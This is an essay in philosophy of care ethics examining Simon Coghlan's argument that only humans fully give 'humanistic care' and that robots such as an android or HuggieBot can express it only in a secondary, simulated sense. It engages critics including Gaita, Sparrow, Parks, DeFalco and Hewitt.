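# Simon Coghlan on whether care robots can give humanistic care

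## Care robots, and the ethics Coghlan learned from Raimond Gaita

Care robots assist or keep company with people who are ill, disabled, old or otherwise vulnerable, at home, in hospital or in aged care. Several kinds already exist, and demand for them is likely to grow as populations age and human carers run short. Much of the debate about them concerns whether they work and whether using them is right. In *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care* (2021), Simon Coghlan, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, asked instead what sorts of care a machine without feelings or experience can give. He also asked whether it could give the most distinctively human sort, which he calls humanistic care. Such care comforts people because they recognise the carer's own humanity in it.

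The question depends on a distinction between functional and affective care. Functional care is practical help such as lifting, feeding, washing, monitoring or giving reminders. RIBA, a large plastic-looking robot with a bear's face and strong humanlike arms, gives functional care when it lifts people onto beds and into wheelchairs. Its touch sensors let a human helper guide it. Affective care aims at how a person feels, and includes comforting, reassuring and keeping company. Paro, a fluffy robot in the shape of a baby seal, gives affective care to isolated older people and to people developing dementia. It registers voices and stroking and responds with what looks like pleasure and affection. One act can be both kinds of care, as when a nurse gently washes an anxious patient while talking to her.

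Paro, the robot seal, only appears to feel pleasure. Coghlan's whole argument assumes that robots will not become conscious in the foreseeable future, however lifelike they get. A lonely person may still feel better for stroking Paro. Whether that comfort lacks something because Paro feels nothing depends on what one thinks human beings give each other when they care well.

Coghlan came to that question through the study of animals. He has a degree in veterinary science, moved into philosophy, and in 2011 submitted a doctoral thesis at the Australian Catholic University, supervised by the moral philosopher Raimond Gaita. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists him as a senior lecturer in Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics and its School of Computing and Information Systems. His papers there deal with the duties of vets to their patients, human dignity, software that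 watches students during online exams, and the harm AI may do to animals. Coghlan's earlier work contains plenty of evidence of Gaita's influence, though the 2021 paper does not cite him.

### The nun on the psychiatric ward

Gaita's moral philosophy goes back to something he saw at seventeen, while working as an assistant on a psychiatric ward in Melbourne, and described decades later in *A Common Humanity* (1999). The doctors considered the patients incurable. Their wives, children and even parents had long since stopped visiting, and many of the staff treated them brutishly. Gaita could see no quality or achievement in them that would ordinarily give someone grounds for self-respect, or that a visitor could praise without talking down to them. A few psychiatrists nevertheless worked devotedly for the patients and insisted on their inalienable dignity. Some of the nurses despised those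 psychiatrists for it, as the Finnish philosopher Lars Hertzberg notes in *Gaita On Recognizing The Human* (2010). Gaita admired the psychiatrists and believed what they said.

Then a nun came to visit. Cordner (2025), in *Raimond Gaita’s Nun and Unconditional Love*, quotes Gaita's account at length. The nun was middle-aged, and only her vivacity struck Gaita until she began talking to the patients. Her way of speaking, her facial expressions and her movements were all unlike those of the good psychiatrists. Gaita saw from the contrast that the psychiatrists had been condescending, and that he had been too. They had all sincerely professed that the patients were their equals, but he realised as he watched her that in their hearts they had not believed it.

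Wynn (2020), in *Spiritual Traditions and the Virtues*, highlights a passage in which Gaita credits the doctors with wisdom, compassion, courage and a capacity for self-sacrificing work, and does not blame any defect of character or imagination for what the nun revealed in them. To explain how she differed from them, Hertzberg points to the apparent effortlessness of her manner. The doctors were perhaps acting on the belief that they ought to treat the patients as equals, and the phrase "treat as an equal" already hints that the person may not quite be one. The idea that the patients might be anything less than equals seems never to have occurred to the nun.

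Gaita was convinced that the nun's behaviour was a response to something real. It seemed to him that the patients had never lost their worth, but that affliction had hidden it and her love made it visible. He says the only support he can offer for this conviction is the purity of her love, which for him "proved the reality of what it revealed". She might well have explained her behaviour in theological terms, but Gaita's conviction does not depend on such an explanation. He calls human beings precious, where an older tradition would have called them sacred.

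The "common humanity" of the book's title refers to this worth, which the patients share with everyone else, including the wicked. Gaita thinks that when parents go on loving a son who has become vicious and vile, their love, too, can reveal him as a fellow human being.

On the ward, Gaita could observe only bodily behaviour, such as a tone of voice, a facial expression or a way of leaning towards someone. An engineer can try to copy each of these. But Gaita took them to express love, which the kind of robot Coghlan has in mind does not have.

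### Why Gaita does not derive worth from capacities

Many moral philosophers explain human worth by pointing to a capacity, as Immanuel Kant did with reason. On such an account, one can name the property that gives a being moral standing and then check whether a particular individual has it. Wynn suggests that Gaita rejects this approach because, whatever property is chosen, some human beings are liable to lack it and would then fall outside the moral community. The patients on the ward would be at particular risk of exclusion. If their worth had depended on reason, or on the capacity for friendship or work, one might have had to conclude that they had little worth left.

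Gaita's alternative draws heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote of another person, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul", and denied that he was merely of the opinion that the other had one. As Hertzberg explains, Gaita takes this remark to mean that pity helps form our understanding of other people's suffering. This reverses the natural picture, in which we first work out that others have minds and pains much like our own and then pity them. Gaita thinks that looking into a person's face while binding his wounds is part of what gives us our concept of pain, and that someone who had never responded in such ways would not fully grasp what suffering is. This also makes pity the standard by which we describe indifference, which is why we call a person callous if he sees another in agony and asks "What is it to me?"

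Love similarly supports the idea that each person is unique. Gaita writes that there is nothing reasonable in the fact that someone's absence can make our lives seem empty. Yet such attachments, which go beyond reason and merit, are part of what gives us the sense that human beings are irreplaceable.

To some philosophers, this sounds as if people have worth only because others happen to care about them. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan reads Gaita this way, and holds that moral status must either depend on some objective feature of a person or be something we confer by caring. Cordner rejects this choice. He borrows a description from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm of a child who finds himself loved simply "because I am". The child experiences his mother's love as affirming a value that is his, rather than as rewarding his qualities or creating his value. Cordner describes the experience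 well, but a critic can still ask whether the child is right about what it shows. Cordner himself says he has not proved that we must accept Gaita's view or reject McMahan's.

Cordner objects to Gaita's wording. Saying that the patients were revealed as "fully our equals" suggests that Gaita measured them against a fixed standard, people like himself, and found that they met it. But Gaita describes the encounter as transforming him. Cordner thinks the nun changed Gaita's idea of what *any* human life is worth, including his own, since he could no longer think that his worth depended on the capacities the patients had lost. This seems a better account than Gaita's phrase, and it makes the difference from a capacity theory even clearer.

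### An objection to the example

Gaita calls the nun's love saintly, and the word matters because he thinks our talk of rights and obligations is a more manageable structure built on the love of saints. He also thinks a mother's love for her criminal son would look like mere partiality if saints had not loved terrible criminals too.

Hamilton (2007), in *Raimond Gaita on Saints, Love and Human Preciousness*, objects that the story cannot support this conclusion. Gaita never says whether the nun washed or fed the patients, protested to the doctors, raised money, or wrote to the relatives who had stopped coming. He says only that the good she achieved was not what struck him. A brief stretch of behaviour does not make anyone a saint, since for all we know she behaved differently the rest of the week. Nor is it clear that her manner expressed love. If she did nothing to improve the patients'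 situation, Hamilton thinks one could reasonably say that they would have been better off with practical help.

Part of this is hard to dispute, since Gaita saw only one visit and the story doesn't justify a verdict on the nun's life. A defender can give up the verdict and keep the example. Hamilton himself indicates how by recalling a remark of the French philosopher Simone Weil, quoted with approval by Gaita, that to know the power of a torch we should look at what it lights up, not at the bulb. On this reply, the example matters because the nun's behaviour revealed the patients' humanity, whatever she was like on other days. Hamilton answers that Gaita would then have no reason to speak of *saintly* love, and that the claims he builds on it would fail.

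The complaint about practical help is weaker. The devoted psychiatrists were already working to improve the patients' condition, and the point of the example is that people can give such help generously, even at some sacrifice, and still be condescending. Gaita also doesn't treat love as opposed to practical work. He uses another example from Primo Levi's memoir of Auschwitz. After the German guards had fled, a seventeen-year-old named Lakmaker, sick and covered in bedsores, threw himself from his bunk in the camp sanatorium. A fellow prisoner called Charles got up in the night, cut the soiled patches out of the mattress and blankets, lifted the boy with what Levi calls the tenderness of a mother, cleaned him with straw and disinfected the floor. Charles showed his tenderness in the way he gave this functional care.

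Coghlan (2017) sides with Gaita in this dispute. In *The essential connection between human value and saintly behavior*, he takes up the idea that saintly goodness is essential to understanding the preciousness of all human beings, traces key parts of it to Weil, and complains that philosophers have neglected and misunderstood it. He also responds to Wynn's earlier worry that if we need religious language to express what is special about such goodness, we might also have to grant that language authority on other matters, such as the existence of God. Coghlan replies that a reader may find some of Plato's myths irreplaceable as metaphors without accepting Plato's metaphysics.

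Cordner has since questioned the "essential connection" itself. He argues that a child could experience unconditional love in a culture without saints, and that saintly love may depend on that early experience more than the other way round. He accepts that a tradition of saintly love may help onlookers to see what a mother's love reveals. Coghlan's claim is about *understanding* human preciousness, so a weaker version of it can still hold, but "essential" then looks too strong.

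The example has a further gap when applied to care. Care has to reach the person who receives it, but Gaita tells the story as an onlooker and includes no word from a patient. He reports what the nun's manner revealed to *him*, and Cordner leaves open how far any of the patients were aware of being affirmed by it.

### Humans, animals and a difference in kind

Coghlan's thesis, *Human and Animal Individuality* (2011), is the fullest record of what he took from Gaita, his supervisor. It contrasts Gaita and the American philosopher Cora Diamond, who both work in Wittgenstein's tradition, with what Coghlan calls the standard approach to animal ethics, in which philosophers construct theories and defend them by argument. The best-known representative of that approach is Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*. Singer compares reason to an escalator that carries us out of sight of where we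 got on. He rests his case for animals on reason rather than sympathy because he thinks reason is more universal and more compelling.

Coghlan objects to theorists' narrow idea of critical thinking about ethics, not to critical thinking itself. He argues that a theory can overlook forms of thought that matter in people's lives, such as an educated imagination or a mature ethical sensibility, and he takes literature seriously as a place where such thinking happens. He concludes that Gaita's approach is the most fruitful. He describes it as centred on meaning and on a responsiveness to human and animal life that critical concepts keep in check. For example, someone whose response is criticised as sentimental has to answer that criticism.

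The thesis also defends Gaita's and Diamond's claim that humans and animals differ in kind, at a time when parts of science and mainstream philosophy had come to see only a difference of degree. A difference of degree would mean that humans have more of something animals also have, such as intelligence. For Gaita and Diamond, the difference in kind lies in what a human life and an animal life can mean to us. Basing it on a capacity that humans have and animals lack altogether would bring back the procedure Gaita distrusts.

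Gaita gives the example of a woman he calls M, who had recently lost a child and was watching a documentary about Vietnamese mothers whose children had died in the bombing. She remarked that it was different for them because they could simply have more. Hertzberg quotes Gaita's comment that she was speaking as if those mothers could replace their children more or less as we replace dead pets. The remark is appalling because a dead child is not replaceable, while someone who gets a new dog after the old one dies has usually done nothing wrong, however much she loved the first. M knew all the relevant facts about Vietnamese women and their capacities, but she failed to see what such a loss could mean in their lives.

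Coghlan (2016), in *Humanism, Anti-Humanism, and Nonhuman Animals*, observes that attacks on the prejudice against animals are often also attacks on the idea that human beings are morally unique. He suggests that an expansive humanism, which keeps that idea, could also overturn the prejudice and give us a richer conception of animals as ethical subjects.

In 2018, Coghlan and three colleagues published a paper on robot pets as an alternative to companion animals for older people. In 2019, he and several colleagues asked whether social robots could make people kinder or crueller. Kant had argued that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people, and the robot ethicist Kate Darling had extended the argument to robots, though critics objected that robots cannot suffer. Coghlan and his colleagues focused on robot animals and found some reason to think that a machine that feels nothing may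 still affect the character of people who handle it, especially children's moral development and how people respond to living animals.

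## What humanistic care is, and why Coghlan reserves its full form for people

Coghlan reaches his definition by narrowing the idea of affective care. Care ethicists, who approach morality through relationships of dependence, often distinguish *caring for* someone from *caring about* them. A person can care for someone by meeting their needs without feeling anything in particular, but caring about them requires conscious concern. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh similarly distinguishes shallow care, which amounts to functional care, from deep care, in which the carer responds with something like empathy. He accepts that shallow care can still be good care.

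Care can also have value apart from its results. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, distinguished goal-directed activities, whose point is some result outside them, from practice-oriented activities, whose point lies largely in doing them. Driving to work is usually goal-directed, and an evening with friends is practice-oriented. Many care tasks are both. Lifting a patient involves raising her from the bed at a safe angle and speed and putting her in a wheelchair, but it can also be a moment when a vulnerable person learns to trust her carer, which matters later when she has to be honest about her symptoms. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let a robot take on the goal-directed part of such a task, but not the rest. Coghlan counts humanistic care as practice-oriented, so how much calmer the patient is afterwards is not a full measure of its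 value.

Nothing so far requires a human carer, since a dog can arguably show concern too. In an article on robots and nursing, Archibald and Barnard remark that health practitioners sometimes see it as their role to "share their humanness" with patients. Coghlan finds in this a hint of what is missing, and he turns to the neurologist Oliver Sacks to explain what it could mean.

### The patient as a fellow traveller

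Sacks thought that a clinician should see a patient both as an organism in need of repair and as a person whose experience of illness calls for imagination and empathy. Coghlan quotes a passage from *The Humanistic Clinician* (2010) in which Sasser and Puchalski combine Sacks's phrases with their own. They describe a humanistic clinician who moves freely between the two ways of seeing and treats the patient as a fellow traveller through the illness.

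Sacks explained the idea at more length in a footnote to his book *Awakenings*, reproduced in the Mind Hacks blog post *Travelling with…* (2006). Some patients suffer in ways so strange that they can hardly communicate them. Doctors make this worse when they ask only yes-or-no questions about symptoms, as if in a courtroom. A patient can answer "What is it like?" only with images and comparisons, so doctor and patient have to find a language together. The doctor must feel or imagine what the patient is feeling without losing his sense of himself, treating the patient as an object, or projecting himself onto him.

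In the footnote, the fellow traveller is mainly an explorer, who keeps the patient company to find out what the illness is like. Coghlan gives the phrase a more sombre meaning, in which the carer recognises the sufferer as a fellow mortal and so as "fundamentally like oneself". This is in slight tension with Sacks's warning about projection, because a carer who starts from likeness may assume that she already knows what the patient is going through. But the likeness Coghlan has in mind is very general. Both can fall ill and both will die, so the carer still has plenty to learn about this particular patient.

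Coghlan calls the attitude of such a carer *sympathetic understanding*. "Sympathy" is his shorthand for a range of feelings that includes empathy, concern, compassion and love. "Understanding" means appreciating what the person fears or suffers, and recognising that carer and sufferer are both vulnerable human beings. Someone can feel empathy without this understanding. A small child, for example, may be upset because its mother is crying but have no idea what it means to face death. Sympathetic understanding often draws on experience, which is why people with cancer seek out others with cancer, and why the bereaved seek out people who have recently lost someone. Coghlan adds that imagination can sometimes make up for missing experience, so a nurse who has never been seriously ill can still have sympathetic understanding.

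Coghlan defines humanistic care as care that can comfort, reassure or console someone because that person recognises that the carer is expressing key aspects of the carer's own humanity. The comfort has to come from that recognition. An anxious patient receives humanistic care if she relaxes in the bath because she can hear in the nurse's voice that he understands how frightening it is to be helpless. If she relaxes only because the water is warm, her comfort does not come from recognising the nurse's compassion, even if he is very compassionate.

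A carer can express all this in small ways, such as holding someone's hand, looking at him in a certain way, or staying with him at a bad moment. Noticing that a person is lonely and bringing him a cup of tea can be enough. Humanistic care doesn't have to include every element at once, since one carer may mainly convey solidarity and another the sense that this person is unique. Coghlan grants that there is no official concept of humanistic care and that others are free to define it differently.

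Coghlan also admits that human carers often fail to give humanistic care. The work can be hard and unrewarding, and some carers have no real opportunity to do more than carry out tasks mechanically. His claim that only people can give the full form of this care is about what people are capable of, so a family cannot infer from it that the overworked staff of a particular care home give much of it.

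### How close this is to Gaita

Coghlan quotes Sacks in the 2021 paper but does not cite Gaita. Gaita's influence on the paper is therefore an inference from other work, mainly the thesis and Coghlan's later paper on saintly behaviour.

The similarities are strong enough to make the inference reasonable. Coghlan writes that a carer can express "the loving sense that the recipient is profoundly valuable and unique", which is very close to how Gaita talks about human beings as precious. In the conclusion of his thesis, Coghlan had called human beings "a singular and irreplaceable sort of animal". Both philosophers also think demeanour is very important. Wynn suggests that Gaita learned from the nun how a person can put a belief in equality into practice with her body. Coghlan similarly thinks that a look or a touch can express an understanding that the carer never puts into words.

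Still, he could have found these ideas elsewhere. Robert Sparrow and Jennifer Parks, two critics of care robots whom he discusses, both stress that people who need care want others to recognise them as unique. Nursing researchers often remark on touch and tone of voice.

The two accounts also differ greatly in whose humanity is recognised. Gaita, who asks what love reveals about the sufferer's worth, holds that the nun's behaviour revealed the humanity of the patients. Coghlan asks what comforts the sufferer, and in his definition the patient recognises the humanity of the carer.

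Gaita's story leaves out the patients' point of view, so it is not clear that the nun gave humanistic care in Coghlan's sense. Coghlan's definition includes that point of view, which makes some cases harder. A person with advanced dementia or delirium may not be able to recognise what a carer is expressing. Gaita can say that tenderness towards such a person is a fitting response to their worth even if it does not console them. Coghlan would need to find at least some recognition, perhaps of a tone or a touch, to say that the tenderness had worked as humanistic care.

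### Should human care be the standard?

Some posthumanists reject the traditional picture of the human being as self-sufficient and set above animals and machines, and they see no reason to judge a robot's care by how human it is. Coghlan calls this response *deflection*, and his main example is the work of Amelia DeFalco at the University of Leeds.

DeFalco (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Posthuman Care*, argues that people who debate care robots tend to reason in a circle, treating real care as human care and human care as real care. Neither "care" nor "human" has a settled meaning, yet they treat both as obvious. DeFalco admires care ethicists for seeing vulnerability and dependence as normal parts of life, but she thinks they should look beyond relationships between humans, because human life also depends on other species and on technology. She therefore proposes to uncouple "care" from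 "human". She is also suspicious of praise for human care, because the societies that praise it leave most of the work to women, migrants and people of colour, for little or no pay.

Much of DeFalco's argument draws on *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series first broadcast in 2012, in which humanlike robots called hubots do factory work, housework and care. An elderly man named Lennart hides his malfunctioning hubot in the basement because he cannot face having it scrapped. Opponents of the hubots form a movement whose name is often translated as "100% Human" and whose logo shows praying hands and drops of blood. DeFalco connects this celebration of blood with the politics of racial purity, and reads the series as a warning about the consequences of dividing bodies into real and disposable ones. This political warning is fair, but it applies less to robots like Paro, the robot seal, because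 the hubots may have feelings for people to ignore and Paro has none.

Coghlan defines humanistic care partly by the humanity of the carer, but he treats it as only one kind of care. He does not claim that all real care is human care, and he counts what animals do as care, so his argument is not circular in the way DeFalco describes. Still, his definition makes it almost true by definition that only human beings can give humanistic care in full, and a posthumanist can agree and then ask why that matters. Coghlan therefore has to show that humanistic care gives people something they badly want and do not get from other kinds of care.

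Some researchers on animal-assisted therapy regard a trained dog as a co-therapist with skills of its own. Coghlan is open to this idea and accepts that animals can arguably feel empathy and sympathy. But a dog cannot hold someone's hand or sit and console them as a person can, and it cannot convey that it understands them as a uniquely valuable fellow traveller. So the same limits apply to robot animals, however advanced.

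The comparison is useful because a dog, unlike a robot, has feelings, can suffer, and will die. If its care still isn't humanistic, then feeling and mortality are not enough, and the carer must also have a human kind of understanding and a human way of expressing it. The comparison does not show that people are worse off with the dog. Someone who is dying and tired of being pitied may prefer an animal that doesn't know about the illness. Coghlan expects posthumanists to object that the example merely repeats the bias they criticize.

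He replies with evidence about what patients want. In a 2016 review of research on compassion in healthcare, Sinclair and colleagues found that patients and their families consistently ranked features of compassion among their greatest needs, and that professional carers often failed to meet those needs. Quoting this finding, Coghlan inserts the word "human" in brackets before "compassion". The insertion is understandable, since the compassion in question came from people, but a strong need for compassion does not by itself show that only humans can meet it. Coghlan partly concedes this, and says that a critic could cogently reply that animals, or in a different sense robots, might provide compassion more reliably. The finding that human carers often fall short lends some support to that reply.

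His other example comes from a nurse named Wilson, who treated people with Ebola and published an account of it in 2015. She had to wear full protective equipment and sometimes felt as if she were trapped inside the body of a robot. Her patients could not see their carers' faces, and the staff could touch them only with gloved hands. This was especially distressing for the children, many of whom were alone in the isolation area because their relatives had died or had not caught the virus.

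This is Coghlan's best evidence that human faces and hands matter to people who are suffering, but it is a strange case for someone who wants to reserve humanistic care for humans. The woman inside the suit was living and mortal and evidently cared about her patients, yet much of the comfort failed to reach them because they could not see her face or feel her skin. The example therefore supports the part of his definition that concerns expression, but it does not show whether a visible face with no feeling behind it would have helped the children. Coghlan draws the fairly modest conclusion that many lonely, sick and disabled people still need distinctively human compassion, and that we do not yet live in a posthumanist world where they have stopped needing it. A posthumanist can accept that as a description of people today and still hope to change what they want.

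### What Coghlan accepts from the critics of care robots

Other critics think human care is so special that robots cannot give anything of the kind. Coghlan calls this view *rejection*. It holds that the idea of humanistic care by robots makes no sense, or that such care depends on deceiving the recipient. Its defenders can still accept some use of machines in care, and may grant that robots are tireless and never abusive, and that some patients would find them less intrusive than a stranger.

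The philosopher Sparrow holds that robots cannot genuinely care because they cannot feel the emotions that caring involves and do not share the frailties of humans and animals, such as mortality and the experience of hardship. He imagines an aged care home staffed entirely by robots, whose residents don't seem to mind. He intends the story to be disturbing, and the residents' apparent contentment is part of what makes it so. Comfort alone cannot explain what they are missing. Sparrow argues that people who receive care also need others to recognise them as individuals and respect them as members of the human community.

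Parks makes a similar point about touch. An old person may long for a pat on the hand, a foot rub or an embrace, and part of what she wants is for another flesh-and-blood human being to find her special. Parks thinks a machine can satisfy this longing only through deception. Coghlan explains that this is an objection in principle. Parks could accept that engineers will one day build a robot with a perfect embrace, and that people will enjoy it, without giving up her objection.

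In *Assistive Care Robots and Older Adults*, Hewitt (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from care ethics, arguing that authentic care has to be reciprocal and responsive. Following the care ethicist Joan Tronto, she lists four elements of good care: attentiveness to needs, responsibility, competence, and responsiveness to how the other person receives the care. A good carer combines these elements, makes judgments when they conflict, and improves through the work. A meal, for example, provides company as well as calories, and help with washing can provide comforting touch.

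Hewitt tests several robots against this standard. One of them, Casper, helps people with cognitive impairments to prepare food, and can remark that its favourite food is pizza. Its designers wrote its lines in advance, and Hewitt doubts that it could cope with the confusion or emotional outbursts that are common in dementia. This is a sound criticism of Casper's script, but language models can now hold unscripted conversations. Hewitt also makes a much stronger claim, that robots will always fall short in caring for human beings "simply because they are non-human". The limits of Casper's script cannot support that claim, so she needs her further point that robots lack the "shared humanity" that makes moral solidarity possible, which is very close to Coghlan's view. DeFalco's complaint about circular reasoning applies more strongly to Hewitt than to Coghlan, because Hewitt is discussing authentic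 care in general and Coghlan only one kind of it.

Hewitt and Coghlan also differ over how much a carer has to do. Hewitt has in mind a relationship that develops as the carer learns about the other person's history and changing needs. Coghlan accepts that the finest care involves such a complex relationship, but he thinks a stranger who brings a cup of tea to someone in a hospital corridor can give humanistic care as he defines it, even if they never meet again. On his account, the carer needs less time and less knowledge of the person, but must share the human condition.

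Because of that demand, Coghlan agrees with the critics that only living human beings, with their frailties and human experience, can fully provide humanistic care, and that in an important sense robots can only simulate it. His standard is in one respect stricter than the one implied by Sparrow's remark about emotions. That remark would no longer apply to a robot that someday had feelings, but the robot would still not be a mortal human being who could truthfully regard a dying patient as someone in the same position as itself.

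Coghlan disagrees with Parks over deception. He accepts that a robot cannot find anyone special, but denies that a person who takes comfort from its embrace must believe that it does.

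## The sense in which a robot could give humanistic care

Coghlan grants that only human beings can give humanistic care in full, so he proposes a secondary sense of the term that a robot could satisfy. On his *expressivist* account, a robot's behaviour can carry the meaning of human caring behaviour even though the robot feels nothing, much as a carved face can look sorrowful though the wood feels no grief. A suitable robot could express sympathetic understanding, and a suffering person could take comfort from what it expresses.

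Coghlan describes this sense as "conceptually parasitic" on the human one. If people had never held the hands of the dying, a robot holding a patient's hand would not express compassion. But he thinks even a simulation can matter to someone who is ill or alone.

### A pillow, a vest, a seal and an android

Coghlan imagines a robot that detects from someone's face or posture that she is especially low, and then gently touches her shoulder or hugs her. She might be socially isolated, or dying of Ebola while the staff are too exhausted or too hampered by protective equipment to hold her. The hug may well calm her. Whether it counts as humanistic care depends on how it calms her, which is easier to see if we start with simpler objects.

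Suppose a patient hugs a hospital pillow and vividly imagines that it is embracing her with compassion. She may know that it is a pillow, and her comfort is real. But the compassion is only in her imagination, and the pillow itself has none.

The Tjacket, a vest that wearers control from a smartphone, applies deep pressure that feels like a hug. The wearer doesn't need to imagine anything to feel this. But the vest expresses nothing, and she relaxes much as she might in a warm bath. Coghlan classes this as merely functional care. He is right that the comfort doesn't come from anything the wearer recognises in the vest, though the label is a little odd for a product sold to calm anxious people.

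Paro, the robot seal, visibly expresses apparent pleasure, but this expression lacks human content because a seal's delight does not suggest that it shares a human fate with the person being cared for. Some robots with human features also fall short. A robot may show a kind of empathy without its manner suggesting solidarity or an appreciation of what the person is going through.

Coghlan's last case is an android with humanlike arms, hands, face and voice. It embraces a frightened patient with apparent tenderness and well-chosen words, and she feels consoled because the embrace strongly evokes what a compassionate human being would do. This case meets all his conditions because the expression is humanlike, the comfort comes from what the android expresses, and other people can recognise the same meaning in it. He adds that the setting matters, and that enough people must respond to the behaviour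 as she does.

For the physical side of the example, Coghlan draws on an experiment with the first HuggieBot, a bulky metal robot covered in foam and fluffy purple fabric. Thirty volunteers, most of them with technical backgrounds, each hugged it twelve times. They were more comfortable with the robot when it was soft and warm than when it was hard and cold, and they disliked hugs that ended too soon. Coghlan quotes the finding that they preferred hugs that squeezed them and released them as soon as they were ready. However, their ratings did not vary significantly with tightness, so the evidence that they liked being squeezed comes mainly from their remarks.

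A third of the volunteers said they had enjoyed the hugs but preferred human ones, because the robot did not understand why a person wanted a hug. They knew they were hugging a robot and still enjoyed it, which supports Coghlan's case. But they missed something very close to the "understanding" in sympathetic understanding.

The *HuggieBot* project at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems went on to build three more versions, with padded arms, an inflated torso and a screen for a face. Its engineers report that a HuggieBot hug can be comparable to hugging a person. To make that comparison, described in the dissertation *HuggieBot*, they put participants under stress, monitored their heart rates and measured hormones in their saliva. The human hugger was a friendly stranger, so the experiment does not compare the robot with a friend or a familiar nurse. Coghlan also could not tell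 from such measurements whether the comfort was humanistic, because pressure alone may slow a heartbeat, as it might in the vest.

### Does the account need stricter criteria?

Coghlan raises the objection that he has given no definite criteria for telling a humanistic robot from a merely affectionate one. He answers that what matters is what the robot's behaviour intelligibly represents, which Sparrow, writing about a very different class of robots, called its "semantic content". One person cannot settle this content by imagining it, any more than one person can decide what a nod means. Coghlan suggests that someone who saw no tenderness in the android would be missing something, rather than seeing reality more clearly than everyone else.

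This is a fair reply to the demand for a checklist. Nobody can list the features that make a face look kind, yet people often agree about which faces do. Disputed cases are harder, because Coghlan expects acceptance of such robots to vary with age, personality, culture and experience of technology, but does not say how many people's acceptance is enough. If half the patients on a ward see compassion and the other half see a puppet, his account gives us no way to decide which half is mistaken. He could reduce the problem by separating recognition from comfort. Patients might agree about what the android expresses even if it consoles only some of them, just as a viewer can see that a film scene is tender and feel nothing.

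### Whether the comfort depends on deception

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argues that people can benefit significantly from owning a robot pet only if they systematically delude themselves about their relationship with it. He considers this a morally deplorable kind of sentimentality, and thinks we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately. The objection seems even stronger when the robot expresses solidarity. A patient who fully understood that the android could not be in solidarity with anyone would apparently have no reason to feel better.

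Coghlan replies that she can take comfort from a vivid appearance while knowing that it is an appearance. She also knows that what it expresses comes from human life. He adds that the sound of a stream or of wind in the leaves can comfort us too. These examples show that comfort need not come from a mind, but they don't help much with the android, because a stream doesn't soothe anyone by seeming compassionate.

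Fiction is a closer comparison. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, suggests that someone who enjoys a robot's welcome may entertain the thought that it is happy to see him without believing it. Readers feel sorrow for Anna Karenina in much the same way, and do not try to console her. Coghlan has since made a similar point with a scene from the film *Sleepless in Seattle*. A woman weeps as she recounts the plot of an old romance, then laughs at herself when the men with her are unmoved. She never believed that the heroine really suffered, so she has no such belief to give up when she laughs.

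If this is right, Sparrow's claim is too strong, since a person can respond to the android with feeling and still know what it is. But some people may not know. Wachsmuth (2018), in *Robots Like Me*, recalls a discussion group he ran in which one student said that people like to be deceived, for example by an exciting film. Another answered that allowing oneself to be deceived is different from deceiving someone else. A person with dementia may not have agreed to any pretence, or may forget that there is one. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) warn that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create an illusion of sentience, which encourages misplaced trust and the unsuitable use of robots as companions for vulnerable people. Coghlan accepts that a robot may deceive some recipients, and his reply does not cover them.

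Even for a patient who is never confused, the comparison with fiction has limits. A grieving reader may feel less alone because a novelist has evidently understood grief, but the care in the novel is for somebody else, whereas the android embraces the patient herself. The embrace can correctly remind her that human beings comfort one another in this way, and perhaps that people in her condition deserve comfort, but she would be wrong to conclude that the android has judged her in particular to be worth comforting.

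The sociologist Sherry Turkle, writing in the *London Review of Books*, describes an old woman who tried to comfort herself with Paro after her son chose to stop seeing her. Turkle comments that Paro "understood nothing", and that the woman felt understood because it gave cues, such as eye contact, that people respond to as if they were in a relationship. The woman was mistaken if she believed that Paro understood her, but not if she only used it to console herself. Even in the second case, nobody else had consoled her.

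Sparrow (2015) argues in *Robots in aged care* that even the contented residents of his imagined robot-run home lack respect and recognition. Coghlan can accept this, since he says that a sufferer may most want and need the touch of a living person, and he leaves the ethics of using such robots for separate treatment. He shows that a person can take comfort from an android without holding a false belief, but it is less clear that she has received care rather than a convincing portrayal of it. Unlike a novel, the android does at least respond to her own distress and adjust its embrace to her.

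### Can outward behaviour be enough?

Others looked for care in outward behaviour before Coghlan did. In *Care is in the Air*, a conference paper that preceded their book chapter *Could a Robot Care?* (2017), Meacham and Studley argue that robots can help to create an "environment of care" whether or not they have feelings. They think meaning arises from movements in a shared situation. They quote the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who located a man's anger in the space between him and the person he is shouting at, rather than behind his gestures. A robot contributes to an environment of care if it responds appropriately to signs of vulnerability and its movements give people reason to expect that it will keep doing so.

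Meacham and Studley argue that we have no direct access to anyone's inner states, yet we form caring relations with other people and with some animals. They conclude that this lack of access is no reason to exclude robots. But a patient who cannot inspect a nurse's feelings may still care a great deal whether he has any. If she learned that his warmth had been an act, she might reasonably feel cheated. Meacham and Studley point out that nurses often control or feign emotion at work. This shows that patients can be comforted despite some pretence, but a nurse who forces a smile at the end of a bad shift may still want his patient to recover.

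Coghlan cites Meacham and Studley's chapter in support of his approach, but his position is more cautious because he treats the robot's behaviour as a simulation of something that humans really do. He also requires more of the behaviour. A robot animal might meet their threshold, but Coghlan would say that it could not express human solidarity.

Wachsmuth defends robots that behave *as if* they care on the grounds that this serves the well-being of the people they look after. He observes that doctors and nurses also keep an emotional distance to protect themselves, and a geriatric nurse told him that robots "help when no one else is there to help". He accepts that the robot would create an illusion of responding to people's feelings, so he doesn't need Coghlan's claim that the comfort can be free of deception. His comparison with doctors is imperfect, because a doctor who restrains her sympathy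 still knows what it is to be ill and afraid, and can use that knowledge when she decides what to say.

Two nursing researchers in Finland and Norway reach a much less favourable conclusion, without discussing Coghlan. Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, start from Katie Eriksson's theory of caritative caring. Eriksson understood caring as responding to suffering out of love and compassion, with responsibility and the freedom to judge what would be good for the other person. Andtfolk and Estman think robots can support such caring by improving safety, helping with routine tasks and giving staff more time, but cannot take part in it because they cannot answer for what they do.

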